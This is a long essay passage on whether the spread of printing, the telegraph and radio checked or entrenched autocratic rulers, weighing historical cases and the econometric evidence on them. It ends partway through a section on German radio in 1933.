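# Has the spread of dual-use technology checked or strengthened autocrats? The historical record and frontier AI

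## What would it mean for a spreading technology to check an autocrat?

Printing, radio, the internet, encryption, satellite photography and automated surveillance all began with a few owners and then spread to many. Authoritarian governments and the people they ruled both adopted them. People have long argued about whether this spread weakened or strengthened authoritarian rulers, and in the last two decades or so political scientists and economists have tried to settle parts of the argument with data.

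People have described the same inventions as threats to autocrats and as tools for them. In June 1989 Ronald Reagan, five months out of office, told a London audience that a revolution in communications technology had set off an unstoppable movement towards democracy in the Communist world, according to Learning on Screen's catalogue entry *Ronald Reagan speech at Guildhall in London* (1989). Nine days earlier the Chinese army had crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. The protesters had used fax machines, which Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, give as an example of opposition groups adopting the latest equipment. Within months most of the Communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen, but China's survived. George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), had already noted that radio, once expected to bring nations together,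 had ended up sealing them off from one another. Aldous Huxley thought that the press, radio and cinema could keep a democracy alive or arm a dictator, depending on their use. Huxley was surely right, but his point leaves open which use tends to win, and under what conditions.

### The terms

A dual-use capability is a technology or skill that can be used for ordinary purposes and also for coercion, war or political control. A camera that reads number plates can collect road tolls and also list the cars outside an opposition meeting. The European Union's export law defines dual-use items more narrowly, as those with both civil and military uses. But it also requires exporters to get permission to sell cyber-surveillance items that buyers are likely to use for internal repression, according to EUR-Lex's summary *Dual use export controls*.

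Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holders to other states, firms and individuals. It includes a student installing a messaging app and an interior ministry buying a phone-tracking system from a foreign company.

An autocrat is a ruler or ruling group that people cannot remove through free and fair elections. The Saudi monarchy is a clear example. Russia's government also qualifies, although it holds elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses expert ratings from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg to count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. Allowing for measurement error, it puts the number of autocracies between 84 and 105. V-Dem's ratings start in 1789, and elections are a poor test for earlier centuries, so for those centuries the word means a ruler with few institutional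 limits, such as Louis XIV of France.

A technology checks an autocrat if it makes repression more expensive, less effective or more likely to drive the ruler from power. Cheap photocopiers check an autocrat if they force the police to hire a thousand more officers to trace leaflets, even if the ruler dies in office thirty years later. A technology entrenches an autocrat if it lets the ruler stay in power longer or at less expense, as when transcription software lets one officer do the listening that used to take twenty.

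Visible violence is a poor measure of either. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) documents a shift among recent dictators from mass terror to propaganda and quiet censorship, which persuade the public that the ruler is competent, so killings can fall while the ruler grows safer. Dragu and Lupu raise the same problem with protests. Human rights statistics improve when the police shoot no one, even if the reason is that nobody managed to organise a march.

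### Four things a technology can change for a ruler

The first is what people can learn. Foreign broadcasts or websites can show citizens how others live and what their own government hides. This matters most to a ruler who depends on a reputation for competence, because a false reputation lasts only while people can't compare their government with others.

A second, distinct change is in how people can organise, since knowing that a minister is corrupt does not tell them when or where to protest. Suppose that ten thousand people would march if each were confident that the others would come. All of them may already despise the government, but nobody marches because each expects to be alone. A leaflet or group chat that fixes a time and place changes what they expect of each other. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a paper on censorship and language models, argues that information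 threatens autocrats mainly by creating the shared expectations that make collective action possible, and that rulers therefore censor selectively. Some criticism is even useful to rulers, because it shows where officials are failing.

A technology can also change what the ruler knows. Frightened people hide their opinions, so the more a ruler relies on fear, the less he may know about what they think. Reading their private messages can reveal those opinions. The phones that let dissidents talk to each other also let the state listen to them and locate them. Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, note that in countries such as Belarus and Iran, state-run telecommunications agencies supplied the internet connection, so they could monitor everything that passed over it.

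Finally, autocrats need loyal agents to watch and arrest people, and technology can change how many they need. The usual example is the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. *The Digital Dictators* (2020), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, gives it almost 100,000 regular employees in 1989 and, by some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, calculates one officer for every 166 inhabitants, and one officer or informant for every 67. The second ratio implies a total of roughly 240,000 people, far below the *Foreign Affairs* range, presumably because the sources define informants differently. By either count, the Stasi was unusually large. By Greitens's figures, the Nazi Gestapo had one officer for about 2,000 people around 1940, and the Soviet Union had one for 5,830.

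An autocrat's agents cost money, but the larger problem is that they can refuse orders. Greitens observes that security forces who balk at a crackdown can bring a dictator down, and that a force strong enough to repress effectively is also strong enough to stage a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, treats a government's dependence on its police and soldiers as one of the few limits on what it can do to its people, since it cannot push those forces too far. The paper predicts that automating their work would weaken this limit. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, offers some evidence of a first step towards such automation. It found that Chinese police agencies that had bought more facial-recognition systems went on to hire fewer officers and to shift towards skilled desk jobs, though this does not show whether the smaller force was any more obedient.

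One device can change all four at once, and in opposite directions. A mobile phone brings news and helps a crowd gather, but it also reveals its owner's location, so the police don't have to follow them in person. Whether phones check or entrench a ruler therefore depends on their net effect, and showing that protesters found them useful doesn't establish that.

### Orwell's rule

The best-known general answer comes from Orwell's essay, which *Tribune* printed ten weeks after Hiroshima. Orwell thought the urgent question about the bomb was how hard it was to make. He argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend towards despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

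Orwell illustrated this with the history of the rifle. He credited the musket, which was effective and simple enough for craftsmen almost anywhere to make, with making the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle that followed was fairly complex, but in his telling it still helped the weak because scores of countries made it, it was easy to smuggle and it used little ammunition. Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. In this example, the number of places where a rebel could get a weapon matters more than the weapon's simplicity. Of the four changes above, rifles mostly affect the last, because a government facing an armed population needs more soldiers who will obey. Orwell thought every development after the rifle favoured the state. He counted five countries able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939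 and only three by 1945.

People who repeat Orwell's rule often leave out its condition, that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A rifle costs no more once the other side has armoured cars and aircraft, but it achieves much less. The rule therefore depends partly on timing, because a new tool may help the opposition for some years, until the state finds an answer. Dragu and Lupu describe a similar lag with digital tools, which activists often start using before government bureaucracies understand what the tools can do.

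Orwell also had "no doubt" that there were exceptions to his rule, and offered his examples as illustrations of a tendency. His remark about radio makes the rule harder to extend from weapons to communications, since radio sets were cheap and spread widely. Whether the rule holds for printing, radio and the later cases has to be checked case by case. Orwell wrote that an atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might equally have returned the world to barbarism.

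### Why the question is hard to answer

Autocracies that have a lot of some technology differ in many other ways from those that have little, so comparing which rulers fell in each group would not isolate the technology's effect.

Rulers can influence which technologies enter their countries. Rød and Weidmann note that the internet reaches a country only with its government's permission, and they found that the autocracies that censored their press most heavily were more likely to expand the internet. Dragu and Lupu's game-theoretic model predicts more generally that a government able to choose will block tools that only help opponents organise and admit tools that only help it monitor them. The technologies common in autocracies are therefore largely ones that rulers expected to survive. If these have done rulers little harm, that tells us little about the ones rulers refused.

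Wealth and politics also affect who adopts a technology early. Stier (2017), in *Internet diffusion and regime type*, argues that the internet at first spread faster in democracies because they had advantages in innovation, and that authoritarian governments followed once the economic gains outweighed the political risk. A correlation between internet use and democracy may then mean only that democracies got connected sooner. Rød and Weidmann make this criticism of the early studies behind the hopeful idea of "liberation technology". Unrest can also drive adoption. Beraja and colleagues show that Chinese localities bought more facial recognition after protests, so a naive comparison would find more cameras where there had been protests and might wrongly conclude that cameras provoke unrest.

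The choice of cases can also mislead, because organisers who mobilise a protest get more attention than those the police arrest before their first meeting. In 2011, for example, *Time* magazine named Wael Ghonim, an Egyptian who had used Facebook to mobilise protesters, one of the world's hundred most influential people. Well before the Arab Spring, the belief that the internet was an insurmountable threat to dictators rested on similar anecdotes, according to the publisher's description of *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, an early book on the subject. Greitens makes the same criticism of research on repression, much of which examines only cases where the secret police had already failed to prevent a protest.

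Studying only the opposition movements that appeared can be badly misleading, because a technology may also stop others from forming. Dragu and Lupu write the probability that a government falls as $(1 - S) \times G$, where $S$ is the chance that the government stops an opposition from organising and $G$ is the chance that an opposition wins if it does organise. Suppose a new technology raises $S$ from 50% to 80% and $G$ from 20% to 40%. The success rate of the movements that appear doubles, but the chance that the government falls drops from 10% to 8%.

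Researchers try to get round these problems by looking for real situations in which a technology spread almost at random. Suppose a country has 1,000 villages, 400 of which have mobile phones. The villages with phones have 21 protests a year per 100 villages, and the rest have 6. The phone company went first to richer villages with secondary schools, which would probably have protested more even without phones, so we can't credit phones with the whole gap of 15.

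Suppose the company's main cable runs in a straight line between two cities and happens to pass near half of the villages. Near the cable, 60% of villages have phones, compared with 20% farther away. There are 14 protests a year per 100 villages near the cable and 10 farther away. So for every 100 villages, being near the cable adds 40 with phones and 4 protests a year. If the cable affects protest only by bringing phones, those 40 villages account for the 4 extra protests, so phones add 4 / 0.4 = 10 protests a year per 100 connected villages. The other 5 protests in the original gap came from differences between the villages that got phones early and the rest.

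The cable in this example is an instrumental variable, an outside factor that shifts who gets a technology and affects the outcome only in that way. The calculation fails if the cable's route affects the outcome in some other way, for example because the army built a road along it and soldiers harassed the villages beside it. No statistical test can fully rule this out. A second limit, which the Nobel Prize's explainer *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) credits to the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, is that the method gives the effect only for those whose behaviour the accident changed, here the villages that have phones because of the cable. It doesn't measure the effect on the rich villages that would have had phones regardless, or on the capital, where governments usually fall.

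The other common method compares changes over time in places with and without the technology. Suppose the ministry licenses phones in the northern province but not yet in the southern one, and over the next two years protests rise from 10 to 16 in the north and from 8 to 11 in the south. Something other than phones, perhaps a bad harvest, was increasing protests in both provinces, so we subtract the south's rise of 3 from the north's rise of 6, which leaves 3 protests that the phones may have caused. David Card and Alan Krueger used this method in the early 1990s, when New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. It works only if protests would have changed by the same amount in both provinces without the phones. Similar trends in earlier years can make that plausible but can't guarantee it, especially if the ministry chose the north because its police expected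 no trouble there.

Even a flawless study of either kind compares places under the same ruler. Suppose phones frighten the government into building a national wiretapping centre. The centre affects villages with and without phones equally, so comparing them leaves its effect out of the estimate, even though the centre may well be what keeps the ruler in power. A researcher could show beyond reasonable doubt that phones caused protests in some villages and still not know whether phones had checked the autocrat.

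## Did printing weaken rulers or serve them?

Johannes Gutenberg had a printed Bible on sale in Mainz by 1455. East Asian printers had been at work for centuries, but until then a European who wanted a copy of a book had to pay someone to write it out. In 1483 the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins a section to set and print Plato's dialogues, when a scribe might have charged one. But the press produced 1,025 copies, while the scribe would have produced one. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made this comparison famous.

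Books kept getting cheaper for more than a century. Summarizing their research in LSE Business Review, the economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold estimated that prices fell 2.4% a year, or 1.7% after adjusting for differences in content and format. Even at the lower rate, prices fall by more than 80% over a hundred years.

The speed of printing first became clear in the pamphlets of the 1520s. In October 1517 Martin Luther, a theology professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, attacked the Church's sale of indulgences, which promised buyers less punishment for their sins. By the end of the year printers as far away as Basel had published his theses, and by January papal theologians in Rome were examining them, according to Zhao's *Rethinking “Distance From”* (2023). The pamphlets usually ran to about eight pages, were easy to hide, and were written to be read aloud to crowds who could not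 read. Zhao cites historians' estimates of at least 10,000 pamphlet editions between 1500 and 1530, with an average print run of 1,250 or more, and of some ten million copies between 1518 and 1530 alone. By comparison, a draft of the economist Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2012) puts the output of all Europe's presses up to 1500 at nearly eight million books.

### Did presses make cities Protestant?

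The Catholic Church was the first major authority to face this flood of print. The pope ruled as a prince only in central Italy, but across Western Europe the Church collected taxes, ran its own courts and decided what anyone could teach about God. Ordinary believers had no way to remove a pope. Within fifty years of Luther's theses, the Church had lost much of northern Europe.

People have credited the press with spreading the Reformation for centuries, though some historians have called the idea ridiculous. To test it, Rubin recorded which cities in Central and Western Europe had a press by 1500, and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In the raw figures, cities with a press were if anything less likely to turn Protestant. Printers went to big cities, bishops' seats and university towns, and the Church was one of their best customers, ordering service books and printed indulgences.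 Places where the Church was strong therefore tended to get presses early and reform late. After Rubin adjusted for city size, universities, bishops, political status and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform, cities with an early press were 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Even then, there was no clear effect in 1530, when one would expect it to be strongest.

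Some differences between cities can't be adjusted for, such as how many townspeople could read before printing arrived. Rubin therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, like the cable in the phone example. Gutenberg's partners and apprentices kept the recipe for casting metal type secret, and the craft spread outward as they moved. Being near Mainz made a city more likely to have a press, and Rubin assumed it had no other effect on whether the city became Protestant. With this method, the estimated effect of a press on a city's chance of being Protestant is much larger, at 52 percentage points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. The published version, Rubin (2014), gives the 1600 figure as a minimum.

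Rubin's own checks give some reason for caution. With an alternative statistical model, the estimate for 1600 was negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Nearness to Mainz also mattered mainly for small towns, so the 29-point figure fits them better than Nuremberg or Cologne. Nearly all the evidence comes from the Holy Roman Empire, the principalities and self-governing cities that covered Germany and some of its neighbours. Spain, Italy and England drop out of the main calculation because each was religiously uniform.

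Zhao challenges the use of distance from Mainz as an instrument for whether a city had a press. By 1480 more than 120 cities, in what are now twelve countries, had presses, so by 1500 a city far from Mainz could get a printer from many nearer places. Zhao argues that if distance from Mainz still predicts which cities had presses, it is probably because neighbouring places resemble each other, so distance from almost anywhere will predict almost anything that varies smoothly across a map.

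To show this, Zhao turned to a related instrument, distance from Wittenberg, which other economists have used to study Protestantism. An earlier regression had found that cities nearer Wittenberg were more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Zhao replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places, including Karl Marx's birthplace and an arbitrary point in the Black Forest, and distance from 24 of them also "predicted" Protestantism. One of the 24 was Rome, which, taken at face value, would mean that being closer to the pope made a city more likely to leave the Catholic Church. Zhao then simulated a square "Germany" in which adoption depended only on distance from one random point. In 94% of 100,000 trials, a regression wrongly found an effect of distance from another random point.

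This weakens Rubin's estimate but does not refute it. Zhao did not rerun Rubin's regressions, which already adjust for region and for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich. In the simulations, a false centre stopped looking important once the regression included the true one, which supports Rubin's estimate if Wittenberg and Zürich really were the centres. But when two forces were at work and the regression got one of them wrong, false findings returned. Mainz is also hard to treat as neutral. Its archbishop was one of the seven princes who elected the emperor, and he had sponsored the indulgence campaign that Luther attacked, so nearby towns may have had reasons unrelated to printing to rebel or keep quiet.

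The 11-point gap is only a correlation, though it does not depend on the Mainz instrument. The case for a large effect therefore depends on how the pamphlets travelled, and Zhao's data can support either side. Among Luther's pamphlets that were printed in several cities, editions from more than 400 km away from Wittenberg appeared on average only about a month later than closer ones. Zhao infers that distance hardly limited access to Luther's ideas, and adds that merchants carried books a long way. But the pamphlets spread so fast largely because printers in one city after another reprinted them, which required a press in each city. Dittmar and Seabold hold that trading books between cities was extremely costly. If they are right, towns without a press were short of pamphlets.

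Dittmar and Seabold's *New media and competition* uses data on printing across Europe from 1454 to 1600 to study how many printers a city had, not only whether it had one. When another firm entered a city's market, book prices there fell by 25%. Dittmar and Seabold sorted religious books into more Protestant and more Catholic by the wording of their titles, and found that Protestant ideas spread most in cities where several printers were already competing when Luther's theses appeared. Those cities were also more likely to pass Reformation laws, which committed them to public schooling and welfare.

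Lively cities might have attracted both printers and heretics, so Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers as their outside factor. A master printer's death could open a local market to competition for reasons unrelated to theology. The assumption that these deaths were otherwise unrelated to religious change would fail if, say, a plague killed the printer and also weakened the town's trust in its priests, but it is more plausible than the assumption about Mainz.

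An earlier version of the paper, *Media, markets and institutional change* (2015), finds that competition among printers made the most difference in cities whose governments had the least legal autonomy from feudal lords. This is probably because a lord could put pressure on a town's only printer, who depended on his goodwill, but if a town had five printers, at least one would print a forbidden pamphlet for money. If so, printing resembled the rifle, which Orwell argued had helped rebels because so many countries made it.

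### Licences, privileges and royal newspapers

Authorities tried bans first. Pope Sixtus IV let the rector of Cologne's university punish printers of heretical books in 1479, and from 1502 Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain required a permit to print or import a book, according to *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021). In 1521 Emperor Charles V banned anyone from reading or owning Luther's works. By about 1525, Zhao reports, printers in 27 cities had nonetheless published at least 778 editions of Luther's pamphlets. The emperor relied on princes and city councils to enforce his ban, and many of them liked Luther's writings.

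Licensing worked better where one ruler controlled the whole territory, partly because it gave printers privileges they wanted to protect. In 1557 Queen Mary I of England chartered the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, giving its members a near-monopoly on printing and the power to search premises and seize illegal books. In 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court, confined presses to London, apart from one each at Oxford and Cambridge, and required printers to get approval for new works from the archbishop of Canterbury or the bishop of London. The Crown needed few officers of its own to enforce these rules, because a stationer who held the right to a title wanted to catch anyone who pirated it, and a hidden press that pirated schoolbooks could also print sedition.

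The French Crown eventually reached a similar bargain. In October 1534 Protestants posted placards against the Mass around Paris and on the door of the king's bedchamber at Amboise. Francis I responded the following January by banning all printing on pain of hanging, but suspended the ban within weeks. His successors settled on a system in which a printer needed permission to publish a new book and could get a "privilege" along with it, the sole right to sell that title for some years. In 1686 Louis XIV's government capped the number of printers in Paris at 36. Officials could watch this small group, which depended on the Crown for its living, much more easily than a few hundred independent printers.

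French readers got around such controls by buying banned books printed in Amsterdam, Geneva and Neuchâtel, and some officials were reluctant to stop them. In 1752 Malesherbes, who oversaw the French book trade for the Crown, had orders to seize the papers of Denis Diderot, the editor of the *Encyclopédie*. According to Diderot's daughter, Malesherbes warned Diderot and hid the papers in his own house. Autocrats had to rely on censors as well as soldiers, and either might disobey.

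Rulers also used printing for their own purposes. Henry VIII's government told every English parish to buy a Bible in English, and the title page of the 1539 edition shows him enthroned, handing the word of God to his ministers, while the crowd at the bottom shouts "God save the King". In 1631 Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister to Louis XIII of France, backed the *Gazette*, a weekly newspaper with a monopoly on printed news, and the king wrote items for it. The Catholic Church used print too. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp published more than forty editions of a single approved prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*, and printed service books helped Rome standardize local rites. Protestant printers still produced more religious pamphlets than Catholic ones, according to German History in Documents and Images (2025).

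### Did the Index of Forbidden Books work?

Catholic authorities moved from banning single books to publishing lists of prohibited ones. The University of Paris issued the first formal index in 1544, Louvain followed in 1546, and Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman index in 1559. The Roman index condemned about 1,000 writings, more than half of them because their authors had left the Catholic faith, though the works themselves contained nothing against religion. Rome kept an Index in force until 1966, according to EBSCO's *Paul III Establishes the Index of Prohibited Books*.

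Becker and his co-authors matched the 2,118 authors on the sixteenth-century lists to a catalogue of books printed in Europe up to 1650. Using the same method as the minimum-wage study, they compared how often printers issued listed and unlisted authors before and after each list. Before the Paris index, an author who would appear on it had a 2.3% chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade. Afterwards that chance fell by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to other authors. Most of the other lists also reduced printing of the authors they named. Printing of the two groups had usually followed similar trends in the decades before a list came out, which supports the comparison. The measured fall may still exaggerate the real one, because printers who dropped a banned author may have printed a permitted one instead, raising the numbers for the comparison group.

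The Spanish and Portuguese lists of banned books had no clear effect. Becker and colleagues think the Spanish Inquisition, founded in 1478, had frightened printers long before Spain had a list, and point out that the ten leading Protestant authors were hardly ever printed there. If they are right, the study finds the smallest effect in the country where censorship was most complete, so its estimate for Spain does not show that Spanish censorship failed.

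Printers closer to the issuing city seem to have complied more. After the Paris index, the chance fell by 2.3 points within 250 km of the city and by 1.3 points farther away, though most differences of this kind were not statistically significant. Political borders may have mattered more. After Venice's list of 1549, the chance fell by 3.0 points in the republic's own territory and 1.2 points outside it. After Munich's list of 1582, it fell by 1.2 points in Bavaria and by close to zero elsewhere. Catholic kings also resisted the pope's indexes. France largely refused the revised Roman index of 1564, and Spain never treated any Roman index as binding, so the Crown or its own inquisitors decided what Spanish Catholics could read.

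The lists of banned books worked best against people still inside the Church. The early Paris and Venice lists reduced the printing of Protestant reformers. By the time of the Roman list of 1559, this effect was no longer detectable, although the Roman and Parma lists still reduced the printing of other condemned authors.

Censorship may also have cost Catholic cities some of their talent. Becker and colleagues compared the birthplaces and places of death of 3,670 notable people in a German biographical dictionary. Cities in the Empire that printed more banned books, given their total output, attracted more of these people. Their paper *The unintended consequences of censorship* (2022) concludes that creative people moved to places that resisted the Index. The relationship is weak, though. Across all the cities, a hundred extra banned editions in a decade went with about 0.12 more notable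 immigrants, and the estimate barely passes the loosest usual test of statistical significance. The relationship is clearer among Catholic cities than Protestant ones, which fits the idea that defying the Index mattered only where authorities enforced it. But this part of the study has no outside factor, such as a printer's death, to help separate cause from correlation, and prosperous, open-minded cities could have attracted both the thinkers and the banned books.

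### Did the sultans ban the press?

Jews in Istanbul were printing Hebrew books by 1493, but the first book printed there in Ottoman Turkish, which used the Arabic script, came out only in 1729. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) attribute the delay to the sultan's need for religious scholars, who told people that his rule was rightful, so that they paid their taxes with less compulsion. Cheap books would have weakened the scholars' authority, which depended partly on controlling religious texts. For example, a sultan who collects 20% of an output worth 100 receives 20. If printing raised output to 110 but weakened the scholars so much that he could collect only 15%, he would receive only 16.5.

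On this account, the Ottomans adopted cannon and muskets quickly because these weapons brought in more revenue and strengthened the soldiers who kept the sultan in power. European kings let printing spread because they had come to depend less on the Church for legitimacy well before Gutenberg. The sultans accepted printing in Turkish in the eighteenth century, once they had other sources of support. The argument also fits the Hebrew press, which did not threaten Muslim scholars.

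It does require sultans who restricted Arabic-script printing. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, the historian Kathryn Schwartz (2017) concluded that the ban was a rumour that began in early modern Europe. According to Ann Blair's (2023) tribute to Schwartz, historians had mentioned four bans, but Schwartz could find only two decrees, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered that nobody should prevent European booksellers from selling Arabic books in the empire. In 1727 Ahmed III authorised Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to print in Istanbul.

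Schwartz traced the rumour to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, a traveller who knew no Arabic. Thevet claimed, without evidence, that two sultans had forbidden printed books on pain of death. A century later Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war and spoke their language, agreed that the Turks did not print but denied that anyone prohibited it. Schwartz thinks the rumour survived because Europeans liked a story about Eastern backwardness and nineteenth-century Ottoman writers liked one in which religion had held up progress.

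If nobody banned the press, Ottoman readers may have been content with handwritten books. Scribes copied nearly all the empire's books and pamphlets until the late nineteenth century, according to *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, and their work circulated from Damascus to Sarajevo and Baghdad. Between 1727 and 1800, Istanbul's Turkish press produced only about 13,000 copies and stood idle for long stretches. If a ban had been holding back eager readers, the press would probably have printed far more once it ended.

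Müteferrika's permission did not cover religious books, though, which were probably the ones most people would have bought. Coşgel and colleagues would predict this restriction from a sultan who wanted the benefits of printing without annoying the scholars. So Schwartz has the stronger argument about an outright ban, but some version of the legitimacy argument may still explain the terms on which the sultan allowed printing. Either way, the Ottoman Empire is a poor example of autocrats staying in power by keeping a technology out. Soldiers and palace factions deposed six sultans between 1618 and 1730. The last was Ahmed III, three years after he licensed the press, and there is no sign that Müteferrika's few books contributed to his fall.

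### Why popes lost more than kings

In Germany the Church lost partly because local rulers wanted it to. Rubin's survey of the period describes princes and city fathers who welcomed reforming preachers as a way to strengthen themselves against the Church, and towns that turned Protestant generally then confiscated Church property. Henry VIII took the English monasteries and made himself head of the English Church. A century earlier Jan Hus had made similar criticisms of the Church in Bohemia. The Church burned him in 1415, and his movement never spread as Luther's did. Becker and colleagues cite a historian who attributes this partly to the lack of a press. But Luther also had a prince who refused to hand him over, and Hus had no such protector at the crucial moment.

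Movements that used print without a prince's backing fared much worse. In 1525 peasants across southern Germany rose against their lords, and their programme, the Twelve Articles, went through some 25 editions in about two months. Printing let rebels in separate valleys make the same demands at the same time, creating the kind of shared expectations that autocrats are supposed to fear. The lords' armies killed tens of thousands of the rebels. Luther, whose pamphlets many of the rebels had taken as encouragement, published a new one urging the princes to strike them down.

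When printing accompanied the fall of a king, his opponents already had money and soldiers. The Dutch provinces that renounced Philip II of Spain in 1581 had their own armies and taxes. In England the king's press controls collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, and over the next twenty years the London bookseller George Thomason collected some 22,000 pamphlets and newsbooks. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, and its leaders had him beheaded in 1649. Print surely helped Parliament raise support, but the surge in printing came after royal authority had broken down. Parliament brought back press licensing in 1643, during the war, because it now had its own government to protect, and licensing did not lapse for good until 1695.

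During the Fronde, a series of revolts in France between 1648 and 1653, printers published roughly 5,000 pamphlets, many of them attacking the chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin. Mazarin won, and Louis XIV ruled for another six decades with fewer printers and more censors. In 1789, more than three centuries after Gutenberg's Bible, hereditary monarchs still governed France, Spain, Austria, Prussia and Russia.

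No study of printing's effect on kings has data comparable to Rubin's. Rubin could compare German cities with and without a press, some of which left the Church and some of which didn't. Every major Western European monarchy had presses by 1500, so there are no similar kingdoms without printing to compare them with. The long survival of monarchy shows that printing was not enough to bring kings down, but not whether they would have lasted even longer without it.

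## Did the telegraph and radio serve whoever controlled the network?

Millions of people sent telegrams or owned radio sets, but every message went through a limited number of lines, offices or transmitters. A government that held those could control what everyone else sent or heard. Printing was harder to control because many people had presses, and a ruler who closed one still had to find the others.

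In the late nineteenth century, a person sending a telegram from Istanbul to Damascus gave a written text to a clerk, who keyed it in Morse code. *Wired Ottomans* (Lewis, 2018) follows such a message through relays in places like Eskişehir, Konya, Adana and Aleppo, where operators took it down and sent it on. Each operator could read it, copy it for the police or lose it.

Radio listeners can receive messages without a telegraph clerk, but they cannot reply. A radio set may cost a few weeks' wages, but a station needs a mast, a strong power supply and its own frequency, and it can be located whenever it broadcasts.

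### The sultan's wires

The telegraph reached the Ottoman Empire during the Crimean War (1853–1856). Abdülhamid II, who became sultan in 1876 and suspended the new parliament two years later, extended the network to nearly every town. By the late 1880s it had about 550 stations and carried more than four million telegrams a year. The state ran almost all of it but relied on the Eastern Telegraph Company, a British firm, for undersea cables.

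The Ottoman sultan ruled from the Balkans to Yemen through governors he rarely saw. By telegraph, orders that had taken days or weeks arrived in minutes, and the palace could move troops towards trouble much sooner, according to Oztan's *Technologies of Rebellion*. It quotes Henry Harris Jessup, an American missionary, who wrote in 1874 that the wires let Constantinople "move the whole empire like a machine". Sultan Abdülhamid was much less keen on the telephone. Unlike a telegram, a call left no written text with a state employee, and he feared that revolutionaries would use the telephone to organise in secret. His government banned private lines until 1908.

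But the telegraph also carried messages to the palace. In the 1860s the government had supported new lines in Anatolia provided that local people paid for them, and they then used the lines to complain about their officials, according to *Anadolu'da Telgrafın Toplumsal Tarihi (1856-1908)*, a thesis on the telegraph's social history in the region. Such complaints could help the sultan, who could not watch his governors himself.

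In early 1906 people in Erzurum rioted over a new tax on domestic animals. They reportedly seized the telegraph office and wired the palace directly to complain about the tax and corrupt officials. The government replaced the governor and sent a commission to hear grievances, according to *Taxation in Turkey* (1906), a report by the Constantinople correspondent of *The Times*. The correspondent added that palace officials had pushed through the new taxes against the advice of the responsible ministers. By replacing the governor, the palace made a concession to the protesters without accepting any blame.

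Petitioners did not always get that much. In Diyarbakır the town's notables twice occupied the telegraph office to demand protection from İbrahim Pasha, a tribal chief who commanded an armed force and had looted towns in the province. Dündar's *1908 Diyarbekir'i, Ziya Gökalp ve Kürtlüğün "Sosyal Problem" Olarak Tanımlanması* dates these protests to 1905 and 1907. Istanbul set up commissions, but they achieved little because İbrahim had protectors in the army and the palace. In Bitlis, when people tried to wire their protests to the capital, the governor stopped the telegrams. That is probably why the protesters in Erzurum and Diyarbakır occupied the telegraph offices.

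The revolutionaries of 1908 went further and recruited telegraph staff. The Committee of Union and Progress was a secret society of officers and officials who wanted to restore the constitution of 1876. One of its organisers, Talat, had been a telegraph clerk. In July 1908 army officers in Ottoman Macedonia took to the hills with their men, and on 23 July towns across the region sent the palace telegrams in nearly the same words, demanding the constitution and often threatening to march on Istanbul within 48 hours. The 47 people named in the telegram from Nevrakop claimed to speak for 83,000 inhabitants. In Serres, where most of the telegraph clerks belonged to the Committee, they pressed Sultan Abdülhamid for an answer themselves, and he gave way that night.

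The thesis on Anatolia calls the telegraph instrumental in ending the sultan's regime. It let dozens of towns make the same demand on the same day, and it let the sultan see at once how far the revolt had spread. But the army mattered more. The government had shipped in ten battalions from western Anatolia, and those in Monastir refused orders to advance towards the rebels, pleading tiredness and lack of supplies. If they had obeyed, the government could have used the telegrams as a list of people to arrest. The evidence also comes largely from official archives and the revolutionaries' memoirs, and the rebels had good reason to inflate their numbers. Nobody can observe how events in Macedonia would have gone without the telegraph.

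The Committee later ruled the empire. Lewis describes how telegrams from Istanbul coordinated the deportation and killing of the empire's Armenians in 1915, when Talat was interior minister. The telegrams used the same network that had carried the demand for liberty in 1908.

### German radio before and after Hitler

Germany offers better evidence on radio, because control of its transmitters changed abruptly while the equipment hardly changed. From 1926 to 1928 German stations had to avoid politics. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties forced a referendum against war reparations, and the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy since 1919, began to broadcast political news and speeches in its own favour. It kept the Nazis and the Communists off the air almost entirely. Nazi politicians spoke on the radio four times between 1923 and Hitler's appointment as chancellor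 on 30 January 1933. In the five weeks before the election of March 1933 they spoke 28 times. Hitler, who had never been allowed to broadcast before, made 16 of those broadcasts.

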